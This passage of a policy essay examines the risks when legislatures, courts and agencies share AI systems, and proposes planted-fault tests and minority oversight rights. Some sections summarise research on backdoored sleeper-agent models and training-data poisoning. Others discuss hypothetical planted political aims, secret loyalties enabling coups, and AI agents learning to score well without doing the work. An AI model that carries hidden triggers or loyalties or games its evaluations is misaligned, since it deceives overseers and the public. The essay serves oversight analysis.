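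Most of the AI spending by individual House offices goes to ChatGPT. A CNBC analysis, reported by Quartz (2026), found that $100,580 of the $113,740 in identifiable AI spending in the year to March 2026, or 88%, went to ChatGPT and the rest to Claude. Stan (2026), in *Congress spends 88% of its AI budget on ChatGPT*, adds that Democrats, the more vocal sceptics of AI, spent the most. POPVOX's *Expenditure trend scan* covers three more months and more vendors, and puts ChatGPT's share at 72%. These sums are tiny and a poor guide to total use because they leave out free accounts and anything the House buys centrally, including Copilot.

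In March 2026 the Senate offered every employee Copilot and a free licence for either ChatGPT or Gemini, according to 404 Media's *Here’s the Memo Approving Gemini, ChatGPT, and Copilot for Use*. The memo recommends Copilot for research, summaries and briefing material, which is often how senators learn what an agency is doing. McDaniel's *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* (2026) reports that by September the Senate had still not authorised more advanced AI tools. FedScoop's *ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot approved for use with Senate data* quotes a researcher who complains that neither chamber publishes a list of approved tools, which makes it hard to compare the chambers with the executive.

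Federal judges have been slower to adopt AI. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of a random sample of 502 judges, of whom 112 replied. About 38% had never used any of the listed AI tools at work, and 22% used one at least weekly. The most popular tool, used at least occasionally by 38%, was the AI research assistant in Westlaw, a legal database. ChatGPT followed at 29%, and one judge had used Claude. Five judges said that AI informed their decisions, and two said they used it to make decisions. Judges with strong opinions about AI may have been more likely to reply, and the survey did not include the Supreme Court.

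No single AI system serves the whole government, but there are fewer underlying models than products. Microsoft built Copilot largely on OpenAI's models, so a senator's aide using Copilot and a judge using ChatGPT may be consulting closely related models. Legal research tools also use models from the big developers, and a judge who uses one of these tools may not know which model it runs on.

Madison relied on the branches' ambition to keep them apart, but their rivalry now encourages them to buy AI from the same few suppliers. People familiar with House operations told the Post that Congress adopted AI quickly partly because its oversight would suffer if it fell behind the executive. That is a sensible worry for a committee facing an agency that can produce a thousand pages overnight.

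In early 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model that anyone could download, local governments and some courts in China hurried to install it. Futian, a district of Shenzhen, introduced 70 "digital employees" built on DeepSeek. The Supreme People's Court had already released its own legal model, Faxin, in November 2024. Each body made its own decision, and the result falls well short of a single national system. An office that runs its own copy of DeepSeek doesn't need the company's permission to keep using it, but that copy will make the same mistakes as other copies.

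The DeepSeek example shows the difference between two dangers that are easy to confuse. Branches can share a judgment and so make the same errors, or they can share a supplier, so that one company's decision affects them all. They can also share a flaw or aim that may stay hidden until it matters.

### The same mistakes in every branch

Even if a committee and a court used different models, they might miss some of each other's errors, because different models often make the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question had four options, so two models that picked wrong answers at random would have matched only a third of the time. Models from the same developer had more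 errors in common, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different developers.

Very accurate models will agree on most questions simply because both are right, so a fair measure of similarity has to allow for that. Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use this one:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

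Suppose two models each answer 90% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right on 81% of questions and would pick the same wrong answer on about 0.3%, so they would agree on about 81.3%. If they instead agree on 90%, their similarity score is (0.90 − 0.813) ÷ (1 − 0.813), or about 0.46. A score of zero means they agree no more than their accuracy alone would produce, and a score of one means they always agree. The full version of the measure also accounts for the probability each model gives to each option.

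Goel and colleagues then had models grade other models' answers, and found that the graders gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after allowing for accuracy. They also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. If an agency drafts its legal argument with one model, and a judge's clerk asks a similar model whether the argument is convincing, the agency may get a better hearing than an opponent who wrote without AI. This is an inference, because the experiments used exam questions and had no human clerk who could disagree with the model.

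The effect on checks can be large even when reviewers share only some of their judgments. Recall the three reviewers who each miss a fault one time in ten. Suppose that in a share *s* of cases all three rely on one judgment, and in the rest they judge independently. The chance that all three miss a fault is then:

*s* × 0.1 + (1 − *s*) × 0.001

| Share of cases with one judgment | Chance that all three miss a fault |
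|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 1.1% |
| 30% | 3.1% |
| 100% | 10% |

If the reviewers share a judgment in 1% of cases, the failure rate doubles. If they share one in 30% of cases, the failure rate is about 31 times what it would be with independent reviewers, and nearly all the failures come from the shared cases. Adding reviewers of the same kind hardly helps, since the failure rate would still be 3% with ten of them instead of three.

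In this model, *s* is also the correlation between any two reviewers' misses, so researchers could in principle estimate it. The 60% from Kim and colleagues is not an estimate of *s*, because it measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. An auditor who asks only whether a payment was lawful has only one possible wrong answer about each payment, so the relevant measure is how often two reviewers are wrong about the same payment. Estimating that would require a large set of real government files with known faults, but the published studies use exam questions and job applications.

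The calculation also holds each reviewer's accuracy fixed, although the purpose of buying AI is to improve it. If three officials each miss 30% of faults independently, all three will miss a given fault 2.7% of the time. If they all switch to a shared system that misses 2%, the public is better off, even though the second and third reviews no longer add anything. Officials were also never fully independent, since they read the same newspapers and attended the same law schools. A shared system is therefore harmful only if its accuracy doesn't make up for the lost variety.

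An average error rate can also hide the fact that a model tends to miss the same kind of thing every time, while tired officials miss different things on different days. A contractor who learns that a certain wording gets past the ministry's system can reuse it, and it will probably get past the committee and the court too.

Shared errors can also hurt people who have done nothing wrong. *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) describes how private insurers use algorithms to approve or deny care for people on Medicare, the public health programme for older Americans. Someone whose claim is wrongly denied can appeal, but the appeal is much less useful if the reviewer relies on a similar system. Schneier and Sanders are comfortable with judges each choosing their own AI tools, but they worry about a big technology company's product becoming dominant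 throughout the judiciary.

A model also influences which questions people ask. The subcommittee that used AI to prepare for its hearing presumably got sensible questions. But an agency that asked the same model what to expect would get much the same questions, and its witness could rehearse the answers. The hearing would then be less likely to turn up anything new, even though nobody had made a mistake.

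### Who can change or withdraw the system

A party leader who wants every branch to change course has to persuade or threaten many people. A company that hosts an AI model can change the answers it gives in every office that uses it with one update, and a government with power over the company may be able to force a change. Two disputes between the Trump administration and Anthropic in 2026 tested how far that power extends.

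The earlier dispute began when Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude to conduct mass surveillance of Americans or guide autonomous weapons. Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and on 27 February GSA removed Anthropic from the government's shared AI platform and purchasing schedule. Washington Technology's *Agencies begin to shed Anthropic contracts following Trump's directive* (2026) reports that the Treasury also promised to drop Claude and that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. On 26 March a federal court in California paused implementation of the order, and GSA restored Anthropic's products. The order applied only to agencies, and the House still had Claude on its approved list in August.

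On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic to stop foreign nationals, including the company's own employees, from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't sort users by nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone (*Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold*, 2026). An official blamed the controls on the company's response to concerns about vulnerabilities (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). The department lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to further safeguards, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July (Addington, 2026, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Anthropic AI Models*).

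Any congressional office or court that relied on either model would have lost it too, without a vote in Congress or a court ruling. An executive department can therefore take a tool away from the bodies that are supposed to check it, even without intending to. The practical harm to Congress and the courts was probably small, because the shutdown lasted less than three weeks and officials could turn to rival products, which a government with only one supplier could not have done. According to the commentary, these rivals also made the restriction hard to sustain.

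The executive has gained influence over which models reach the public. An executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" that gives the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that this is licensing in practice, although the order says it creates no licensing requirement. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* agrees, and adds that the administration reportedly finalised the framework in early August but declined to publish it. Legislators therefore can't read the terms that may determine when they get their own AI tools.

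A 2023 blog post, Marginal Revolution's *AGI and the division of powers within government*, raised the question of who in government would control access to a very capable system. It considered whether a president could claim that the system was a weapon and veto other people's access, and whether a party that won the presidency and both chambers would have a monopoly on it. In either case, the branches would no longer share a source of judgment, but Congress might be worse off than if they did, because it would be trying to check a much better-informed executive with inferior tools. Giving every branch the same system avoids that imbalance but exposes them all to the same mistakes.

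A supplier can also affect a branch's work without withdrawing anything. Microsoft designed Copilot to decline political requests, so it refuses when House staff ask it to criticise a party or a politician. Staff can see the refusal and write the criticism themselves. An update that made summaries of certain contracts slightly less detailed would be much harder to notice, particularly if the auditors used the same product.

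### Flaws and aims that testing might miss

If enough people check a system's answers, they will find its ordinary mistakes. A hidden flaw appears only under particular conditions, so a system can pass its tests and still fail in real use. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) deliberately trained models to write secure computer code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. Training on prompts designed to provoke it could even make the problem worse, because the models learned to recognise their trigger more precisely and behaved well in the tests.

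Planting a flaw may not require control of the company that trains the model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly and colleagues added altered documents to the training text of models of different sizes. At every size tested, about 250 documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared, even though the largest model had learned from far more text than the smallest. Gibberish is harmless and easy to spot, and the experiment leaves open whether so few documents could plant a subtler flaw.

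A planted aim would work in a similar way. Someone inside a developer might train a model to protect a particular politician, for example by describing contracts linked to that person as routine. If the ministry, the legislature's committee, the auditor and the court all used the model, each would receive an innocent-looking summary. There is no public evidence that anyone has done this to a system a government uses. The experiments show that people can plant hidden behaviour and that it can be hard to remove.

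Bad behaviour might also spread between systems that start out sound. AI agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves, could learn from one another to score well without doing the work properly.

Most of the AI tools in Congress and the courts answer one person at a time, so this possibility barely applies to them yet. It would matter more if an agency's AI agents wrote reports and a legislature's AI agents checked them.

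### Two forecasts of where dependence leads

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over society without any AI system seizing power. In the paper's account, governments serve their citizens partly because of elections, but also because they need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars, which people can refuse to do. As AI takes over more of this work, a government needs its citizens less. Officials who insist on slower processes with humans in charge lose ground to rivals who don't. Similar changes in the economy and culture reinforce the political one, for instance when companies that employ hardly anyone use their wealth to influence the law.

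*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) builds on this argument by defining control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This requires accurate information about the world, among other things, and people can lose control even if no AI system gains it. A legislature might keep all its legal powers while its members vote on bills that AI drafted, after reading AI summaries of agency reports that AI also wrote. Chin and colleagues think systems far below superhuman ability can cause such losses.

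The weakest step in the argument is the assumption that people will watch this happen and not stop it. Some officials are already setting limits. Senator Elissa Slotkin lets her staff use AI to speed up their work, but not to produce final products such as speeches, and her office makes unannounced checks. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to put those who show this kind of restraint at a disadvantage, and there are small signs of this in Congress. A Republican press secretary in an office with strict rules told the Post that other offices had an unfair advantage. The House's reason for adopting AI, that it must keep up with the executive, also fits their argument.

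Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) are more worried about deliberate seizures of power. *AI-Enabled Coups* points out that anyone who tried to take over a state has needed help from many people, who could refuse. Soviet soldiers did not storm the Russian parliament in August 1991, and the coup failed. AI systems could replace the people who might refuse. A head of state could order military and civilian systems built to obey only the leadership. People at a developer could build secret loyalties into models that other institutions then adopt. Or a few people could keep exclusive access to systems far better at strategy and cyberattacks than anyone else's.

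Secret loyalties would be especially dangerous in an AI system that several branches shared, because the bodies that should expose them would be using the same system to investigate. But a system that obeys only the president could help a coup even if Congress and the courts had never used AI. Using different models in different branches would therefore protect much better against secret loyalties than against a system that obeys only the president.

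The Pentagon dispute is an early, mild example of the conflict that Davidson and colleagues describe. Anthropic refused to permit certain uses of its AI, much as an officer might refuse an order, and the government tried to replace it. The refusal acted as a check, but it came from a private company that voters had not chosen and that might have decided differently.

Both arguments are forecasts. Tests have shown that models repeat one another's errors and favour similar models, and the June shutdown showed that one department's order can cut off every user's access to a model. So far, no one has documented a case in which a legislature and a court both missed an abuse because they had consulted the same AI system. No one has used AI to carry out the kind of coup that Davidson and colleagues fear, either.

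Dependence on AI is also still modest. Half of the judges who answered the survey said they didn't use AI in their work, and one House press secretary estimated that it saved her three or four hours a week. Such people could easily manage without it. A committee whose staff can still read a 900-page file could lose its AI system for three weeks, as users of Fable 5 did, and carry on. If it had replaced those staff with the system, it would have to wait for the system to return, and until then it would have little basis for questioning what an agency told it.

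## Which lessons from party control apply to branches that share an AI system?

Political scientists count two bodies with identical aims as one veto player. Bodies that rely on the same judgment can be counted as one in the same way, and this is the lesson from party control that applies best to branches that share an AI system. If a ministry, an auditor and a court all rely on one AI summary of a contract, the contract has been reviewed only once, however many officials signed it.

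The number of independent judgments can change from one question to the next. A cohesive party gives its members a common aim on most things it cares about, but a shared AI system makes the branches less independent only where officials accept its answers. An auditor who uses it to tidy up a report but reads the invoices herself is still an independent reviewer. To count independent judgments, an investigator has to ask how each body learned the decisive fact, which a list of the software each one has bought won't show.

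### Separately built systems can fail together

Buying a different system for each branch seems like an easy way to raise the count. Engineers tried something similar decades ago with N-version programming. Several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. The method works best if the versions fail on different inputs.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs that used radar data to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another, and each program had to pass 200 test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the answers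 with those of a reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. If their failures had been unrelated, two or more programs would have failed on the same case about 126 times. It actually happened 1,255 times, including two cases in which eight programs failed together.

Programmers can make the same mistakes without copying one another. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which is false when a computer rounds its numbers. At least two overlooked one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. The early analysis found that all the common faults involved programs from both universities. When asked which parts of the problem were hardest, the programmers gave surprisingly similar answers.

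Algirdas Avizienis, a pioneer of N-version programming, and his former students objected that a more rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that a NASA group had since reached the same conclusion as they had, using programs developed by a method close to the one their critics favoured. The reply also shows that voting helped. A single program failed in about 700 of every million cases on average, while a vote among three failed in about 40. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed in about one.

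Programs written by AI systems also fail together more often than chance predicts. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to AI coding agents and selected 48 of the resulting programs for a new test of a million cases. The programs failed together on 429 cases, against about 115 expected by chance, and many of these joint failures came from hard or ambiguous passages in the specification. Voting in threes still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and 11,844 of the 17,296 trios never failed.

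In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. A vote among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from one model, that share fell below 30%. Changing the model helped much more than changing the programming language or the wording of the request. An agency and its auditor therefore probably gain little independence by giving the same model different instructions.

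These experiments are about code, and nobody knows whether the same percentages hold for contracts and case files. But government files surely have ambiguous passages too. A badly drafted statute could mislead every AI system that reads it, whoever built the system, and might mislead human readers in the same way.

### Choices made before anyone votes

By the time Chinese delegates voted on their premier in 2023, the party had spent most of a year settling on a candidate. Ruling parties do much of their work before a vote, by choosing officials, setting agendas, revising drafts and controlling information. Each method has a counterpart in an office that uses AI.

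Procuring AI systems is the counterpart of staffing. *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe 2026) argues that if a few AI systems could do nearly all of a department's work, their design would matter at least as much as who heads the department. The Senate confirms department heads in public, after hearings, but it doesn't confirm the AI systems that departments buy. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo 2026) cites a government inventory in which federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI, 445 of them classed as high-impact.

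Default settings can determine what gets considered, as a legislative agenda does. Suppose an auditor's system ranks contracts by risk and shows the top 20. Someone, perhaps a programmer who has never worked with auditors, chose how to calculate the risk and how many contracts to show. The contract ranked 21st escapes scrutiny in the same way as a bill that party leaders never schedule.

Drafting tools have a similar effect, because people who receive a competent first draft tend to argue about its details and forget the options it left out. Search tools can hide a problem more completely. If the system has filed a new bridge under repairs, a committee aide who searches for unauthorised construction will find nothing and have no reason to search again.

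This lesson applies well to a shared AI system as a guide to where to look, although a party controls these stages to get a result, and a default setting may have no purpose behind it. In both cases, a legislature that waits for the finished report starts checking too late. It should see the purchase contract, settings and test results before officials begin to depend on the system, and again when the supplier changes it. Caputo would treat some updates as amendments to the rule the system applies, so an agency would have to follow a legal procedure before making them.

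### Busy offices and hard cases

An assembly can hold debates, question ministers and receive thousands of proposals without ever refusing a law, and a congressional committee can fill a year with hearings that threaten nobody in office. With AI, this sort of activity takes much less work. An oversight letter that took an aide a day may now take ten minutes, so a committee could triple its output without any new thinking about the agency. Letter counts will then be least useful as a measure of oversight in the years researchers most want to compare.

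The same problem exists inside agencies. Caputo describes an agency that recently took three years to change one number in an air-quality standard. It had to process 700,000 public comments, and it introduced the rule with a 200-page explanation. With AI, it could have answered every comment within a week. A court checking whether the agency had considered the comments would see a complete record but would not know whether any official had considered even one of them.

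So this lesson applies more strongly to AI than it did to parties. A record of the payments an auditor stopped or the clauses a committee removed, and of who or what spotted each problem, would be better evidence that a check works. But a low count may only mean that ministries behave well, which is a reason to test reviewers on known faults.

Levinson and Pildes feared that courts could stand up to the government mainly when other checks were already working. Human review of AI has a similar weakness. Officials can easily check a two-page summary of a three-page letter. They are more likely to trust the system when the file is long and technical and the deadline is tomorrow, which is also when mistakes are hardest to see. People deferred in this way before AI. Caputo recalls that Justice John Paul Stevens admitted, during the Supreme Court's deliberations over a technical pollution case,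 "[w]hen I get so confused, I go with the agency."

A second AI system may not help much with such a file either. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of any problem are harder than others and lead different people to make the same mistakes. If that is also true of models, agreement between two of them is weakest as evidence on hard cases, where a busy official most wants a second opinion.

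The lesson from party control applies only partly to branches that share an AI system, because the causes differ. Judges under a unified government may see the problem and fear retaliation, but they can overcome that fear, as the Supreme Court did when it struck down Trump's tariffs. A clerk who believes a misleading AI summary doesn't see the problem, so courage won't help, but more time and a smaller caseload might.

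### Can officials still do the work?

Soviet deputies revived powers that had been idle for decades, partly because many of them still used the necessary skills in their ordinary jobs. The party had kept them from using those skills against it, but not from practising them elsewhere. Officials who leave their reading to an AI system may stop practising, so the lesson also applies to branches that share one, and the danger of losing the skills could be greater than it was under the party.

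Some of the clearest evidence on lost skill comes from medicine. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* on four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found growths in 28.4% of cases in the three months before the AI arrived and 22.4% in the three months after. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload may explain some of the drop, but it occurred among experienced doctors and within a short period.

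Reviewing a budget is different from examining an image of a colon, so it would be rash to expect the same drop among auditors. A drop would also be hard to notice, because a legislature rarely learns what its staff overlooked, whereas hospitals record how often doctors find growths.

An agency can also lose skills when officials leave. Caputo points out that the US government is cutting its expert workforce just as it takes up AI. Since February 2025 the administration has ordered large staff reductions, and in 2026 it removed the usual protections against dismissal from some career posts. People who have relied on AI for a year could probably recover their skills with practice, but an agency that has dismissed its senior analysts and stopped training junior ones would have nobody left to practise.

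A modest precaution is to keep doing some work without AI. If an audit office had its staff review one in 20 files this way, chosen at random, they would stay in practice and the office could judge its system against their work. Those reviews would be slower, and might contain a few more mistakes if the system is better than the staff.

### Testing for lost independence

The simplest sign of trouble is a fall in disagreement. Before the branches adopt an AI system, a researcher could record how often a committee queries a ministry's figures, how often the auditor objects to spending that the committee accepted, and how often courts annul decisions that both had passed. If all three rates fall after adoption, the bodies may have begun to rely on the same judgment.

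They may also have begun to make fewer mistakes, which would produce the same fall. Party politics affects the figures too, because conflict with the executive usually rises when the president's opponents control Congress, with or without AI. An increase caused by party rivalry could easily hide a loss of independent judgment. Comparing committees that adopted AI early with those that adopted it late, within the same Congress, would partly separate the two effects.

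A planted-fault test avoids most of it, because the researcher knows the right answers. She takes copies of 200 closed spending files and adds one unlawful item to each, such as a new bridge among the repairs. Committee staff and auditors review the copies separately, mixed with untouched files so that they can't assume every file contains a fault. If their misses are unrelated, the number of faults that both should miss is:

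committee's misses × auditors' misses ÷ number of planted faults

Nogueira and colleagues use the same formula for pairs of programs. The table shows invented results for three versions of the test.

| | Nobody uses AI | Both use system A | Committee uses A, auditors use B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults the committee misses | 50 | 40 | 40 |
| Faults the auditors miss | 40 | 30 | 35 |
| Faults both would miss by chance | 10 | 6 | 7 |
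| Faults both actually miss | 14 | 24 | 12 |

System A improves both the committee and the auditors, so anyone who tested it with only one of them would recommend it. But when both use it, the number of faults that get past both rises from 14 to 24. If the auditors use System B instead, they do slightly worse than with A, but only 12 faults get past both bodies.

Chance can't explain the 24 shared misses. With 40 misses by the committee and 30 by the auditors among 200 files, chance alone would produce six shared misses on average, with a standard deviation of about two, so 24 is nearly nine standard deviations above the average. A smaller test would be much less informative. With 20 files and the same error rates, the committee would miss four faults and the auditors three, and they would share at least two misses by chance about 9% of the time.

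The column without AI is essential because some faults are hard for everybody to find. Even reviewers who share nothing will miss the hardest ones together, which is why both miss 14 in that column rather than ten. The warning sign is how much this overlap grows after the bodies adopt a common system.

Someone other than the system under test also has to invent the faults. In their reply, Knight and Leveson mention an experiment by Shimeall and Leveson in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults behind joint failures, and they suggest that people who write tests may make the same mistakes as people who write programs. Retired auditors and losing bidders might think of tricks that neither the staff nor the supplier would. A system might also recognise a test and behave better than usual, so the planted files have to look like the rest.

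The researcher can then find the cause through repeat review, which in the example means giving the 24 shared misses to people who work without AI and, separately, to a different model. If the people find most of the faults, system A is probably the cause of the misses, but if they miss them too, the cause may be how the ministry keeps its records. Repeat review also works on real decisions with no planted faults, although nobody then knows the right answer for certain. Before 1986, some engineers had proposed accepting a program's output as correct whenever a second program agreed with it, which is unsafe because both programs can fail in the same way.

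Disagreement between two systems is more useful than agreement. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that ran two programs and turned the signals red if their results differed. If the ministry's system and the auditor's system classified a payment differently, a treasury could similarly hold it until a person had read the file. This would miss errors that both systems make, but it would direct scarce human attention to cases where at least one is wrong.

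### What the opposition would need

Levinson and Pildes wanted to restore checks under unified government by giving powers to people who still have a reason to use them. They drew on countries where the losing party keeps some control over inquiries, audits or access to the courts.

Germany has some of the strongest opposition rights. The Bundestag's *Committees of inquiry* explains that the German parliament must set up a committee of inquiry if a quarter of its members ask for one. The committee can summon witnesses and put them under oath. The right to start an inquiry would achieve little if the majority could then refuse to hear the evidence. In 2002 the Federal Constitutional Court held that a sufficiently large minority on the committee also has rights to take evidence.

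A matching right for AI would let a quarter of legislators force an inquiry into an AI system the government uses and obtain its settings, logs and test results. They would also need a way to analyze this material independently. If the ministry hands over 100,000 pages and the opposition searches them with the ministry's own model, the opposition may overlook the same things the ministry did.

German experience also shows how such rights can fail. After the 2013 election, the governing parties held about four-fifths of the seats, so the whole opposition fell short of a quarter. One opposition party asked for additional rights, and the Federal Constitutional Court (2016) rejected the request. Committee chairs are less secure. Before the 2025 election, opposition parties chaired 11 of the 25 committees, always including the budget committee, according to SGI's *Legislative Capacity for Guiding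 Policy*. In May 2025, the far-right AfD received none of the six chairs its size would have entitled it to, according to Brussels Signal's *AfD gets no committee chairmanships in German parliament* (2025). A minority's access to its own AI system would need firmer protection than custom, especially if most members dislike that minority.

Britain's Public Accounts Committee, which is chaired by a member of the opposition, works from the reports of the National Audit Office. An equivalent rule for AI would bar auditors from relying on the model used by the departments they audit. Such a rule matters more than giving every office in government a different system. Two bodies need different systems only when one is supposed to catch the other's mistakes, so ministries that never check each other can safely share one.

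Since 1974, 60 members of either chamber of the French parliament have been able to send a new law to the Constitutional Council before it takes effect. A legislature could let a similar number of members demand a review without AI, in which named staff examine a bill or contract from the original documents and sign their findings. Reviewing everything this way would be far too slow, so each group might have a fixed number of demands a year. Ministries would not know in advance which files a group would choose, so they would have a reason to be careful with all of them.

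Levinson and Pildes also wanted the minority in Congress to be able to make more use of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for the legislature. The office would be well suited to running planted-fault tests, because it has the staff and both parties might believe the results. A majority that has just bought an AI system for every committee has little reason to look for its flaws, but the minority does.

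Another of their remedies was a civil service insulated from party control, so that some people inside the executive would keep their own view of the law and the facts. In the United States, *Trump v. Slaughter* ended much of the protection from dismissal for the heads of independent agencies, and the new at-will posts reduce it for career staff. O'Keefe explains why AI could weaken this independence further. Civil servants and soldiers must obey the law, can go to prison for breaking it, and often disagree with the president, whereas a government could build AI systems to obey without exception. A similar remedy for AI would be job security for the people who choose, configure and test these systems, so that an engineer who reports a suspicious setting doesn't lose her job for it.

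The last remedy was to require more than a simple majority for certain decisions, which gives the minority a say even under unified government. LawEuro's *Act on the Federal Constitutional Court* shows that in Germany, constitutional judges elected by the Bundestag need two-thirds of the votes cast, so a governing party usually has to find candidates its rivals can accept. A legislature could require the same majority before all the branches adopt a common AI system. But it should let a simple majority drop the system. Fidesz used supermajority rules to lock in its own choices, and such rules could also keep a faulty AI system in place.

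These remedies were designed for cases where officials see a problem but have no motive to raise it, so they give rivals who do have a motive the means to act. When branches share an AI system, the rivals also need a separate view of the facts. Otherwise, two-thirds of the chamber may approve a mistake as readily as half would. At a minimum, each branch should buy its AI products separately, which works only if suppliers disclose the underlying model each product runs on. The minority should also have its own budget, because otherwise the majority will choose the minority's tools.

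### Proposals for dividing AI power

O'Keefe's plan is among the most detailed of several proposals for dividing control of AI within government. Congress would list "Protected Use Cases", such as criminal investigations, domestic intelligence and military deployments inside the country, and ban most AI from them by default. To use a system for one of these purposes, the president would send Congress a description of it, with test results, safeguards and a list of authorised users. Congress could negotiate changes before passing a law to approve that system. Narrow AI tools and testing would be exempt. Officials who knowingly broke the ban would face civil and criminal penalties, as would suppliers who helped them.

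O'Keefe would also create a Congressional AI Research Office with separate majority and minority staff, plus some shared experts. He doesn't want Congress to depend on the executive's AI bodies for advice. The office could run its own tests, but he expects it to rely heavily on evaluations by outsiders and by the executive, so it would still depend partly on the executive.

O'Keefe himself raises the most obvious objection, that Congress is polarised, gridlocked and poorly equipped to judge complex technology. He answers that automating the executive without stronger oversight would be disastrous, so Congress needs more expertise. Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully*, which also argues for spreading power beyond the executive's discretion, adds that a crisis can overcome congressional inertia and that a serious AI incident might do so. But rules written in the weeks after a disaster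 may be poor, and a slow loss of independent judgment might never produce a disaster that anyone recognises.

Levinson and Pildes's argument suggests a different objection, that a Congress run by the president's party would approve whatever the president sent. The Senate filibuster reduces this danger, but it also lets a determined minority block a useful system. Enforcement is also weak, because the federal prosecutors who would bring criminal cases work for the president. The minority staff may therefore be the most valuable part of the plan, because they would have a motive to find faults and the technical means to look for them, even when the vote was a formality.

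*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes treating some AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside the people, the state and businesses, with checks and balances among all four. This status describes the power such systems have, and the paper doesn't claim that they are persons. The scheme may help with the power of AI companies over the public. It is less useful when a legislature relies on the same model as a ministry, because that problem arises between parts of the state, which the scheme treats as one actor.

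Caputo is more optimistic about AI than O'Keefe. He argues that expert agencies have become too complex for courts, Congress and the public to understand, and that courts have responded largely by checking whether an agency followed the right steps. Caputo thinks AI could let courts test the substance, for example by finding the assumption on which a long technical argument depends. He would require a dossier on each system used in an official decision, recording its purpose, its versions and how the agency evaluated and monitored it. Judges would give more deference to agencies that had audited their AI against set standards, a principle he calls "deference to audit".

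Caputo is surely right that a committee with AI can examine far more of an agency's work than one without it. If overseers were banned from using AI, a few aides would have to deal with 700,000 comments. But if the agency, its auditor and the judge's clerk all used similar models, all three could miss the same error. The agency could then pass its audit despite the error and receive more deference in court because it had passed. Before deferring, judges would need to know which models the auditor used and how many of the agency's planted faults the auditor had caught.

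## Where does the comparison between a party and an AI system fail?

A party that runs several branches wants them to carry out its programme, please its supporters and follow its leaders' current priorities. An AI system that several branches share may not push its users in any particular direction.

Random mistakes can do less harm than deliberate ones. Suppose auditors have to catch 100 unlawful payments, 90 of them for $10,000 each and ten for $1 million each. If a shared AI system misses one payment in ten at random, about $1.1 million gets through on average. A party that can protect only ten payments will choose the ten largest, so $10 million gets through. Random mistakes also hurt the government's friends as often as its enemies, and they won't keep anyone in office.

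On the other hand, a party's aims are public enough for outsiders to guess where it will block a check. Under Jacob Zuma, for example, anyone wondering what South Africa's parliament was failing to investigate could have started with the Guptas. Outsiders can't guess in this way where an AI system with no aim will fail. A hidden aim would be worse, because the system could protect the big payments without giving outsiders any idea whose they were. A shared AI system is therefore less dangerous than a party if it has no aim, but more dangerous if it has a hidden one.

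The company behind a model has aims too, but some of them are public. During the dispute over Claude, the Pentagon said it would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command", according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered that the company's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons concerned broad areas of use, not operational decisions. Both sides knew what the limits were and could argue about them in court. If a model summarised contracts with a slant, they would have nothing so definite to argue about.

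### Advice and orders

A party gets officials to obey by controlling their careers, but an AI system can't deny a judge a promotion. A committee chair who wants to embarrass a ministry will still want to after reading an AI summary of its 900-page contract file. If something in the summary looks odd, the chair can hire an expert, call the losing bidder or read the whole file. A Chinese court president who loses an argument in the party committee has no similar options. This difference makes a shared AI system less dangerous than a party, probably much less.

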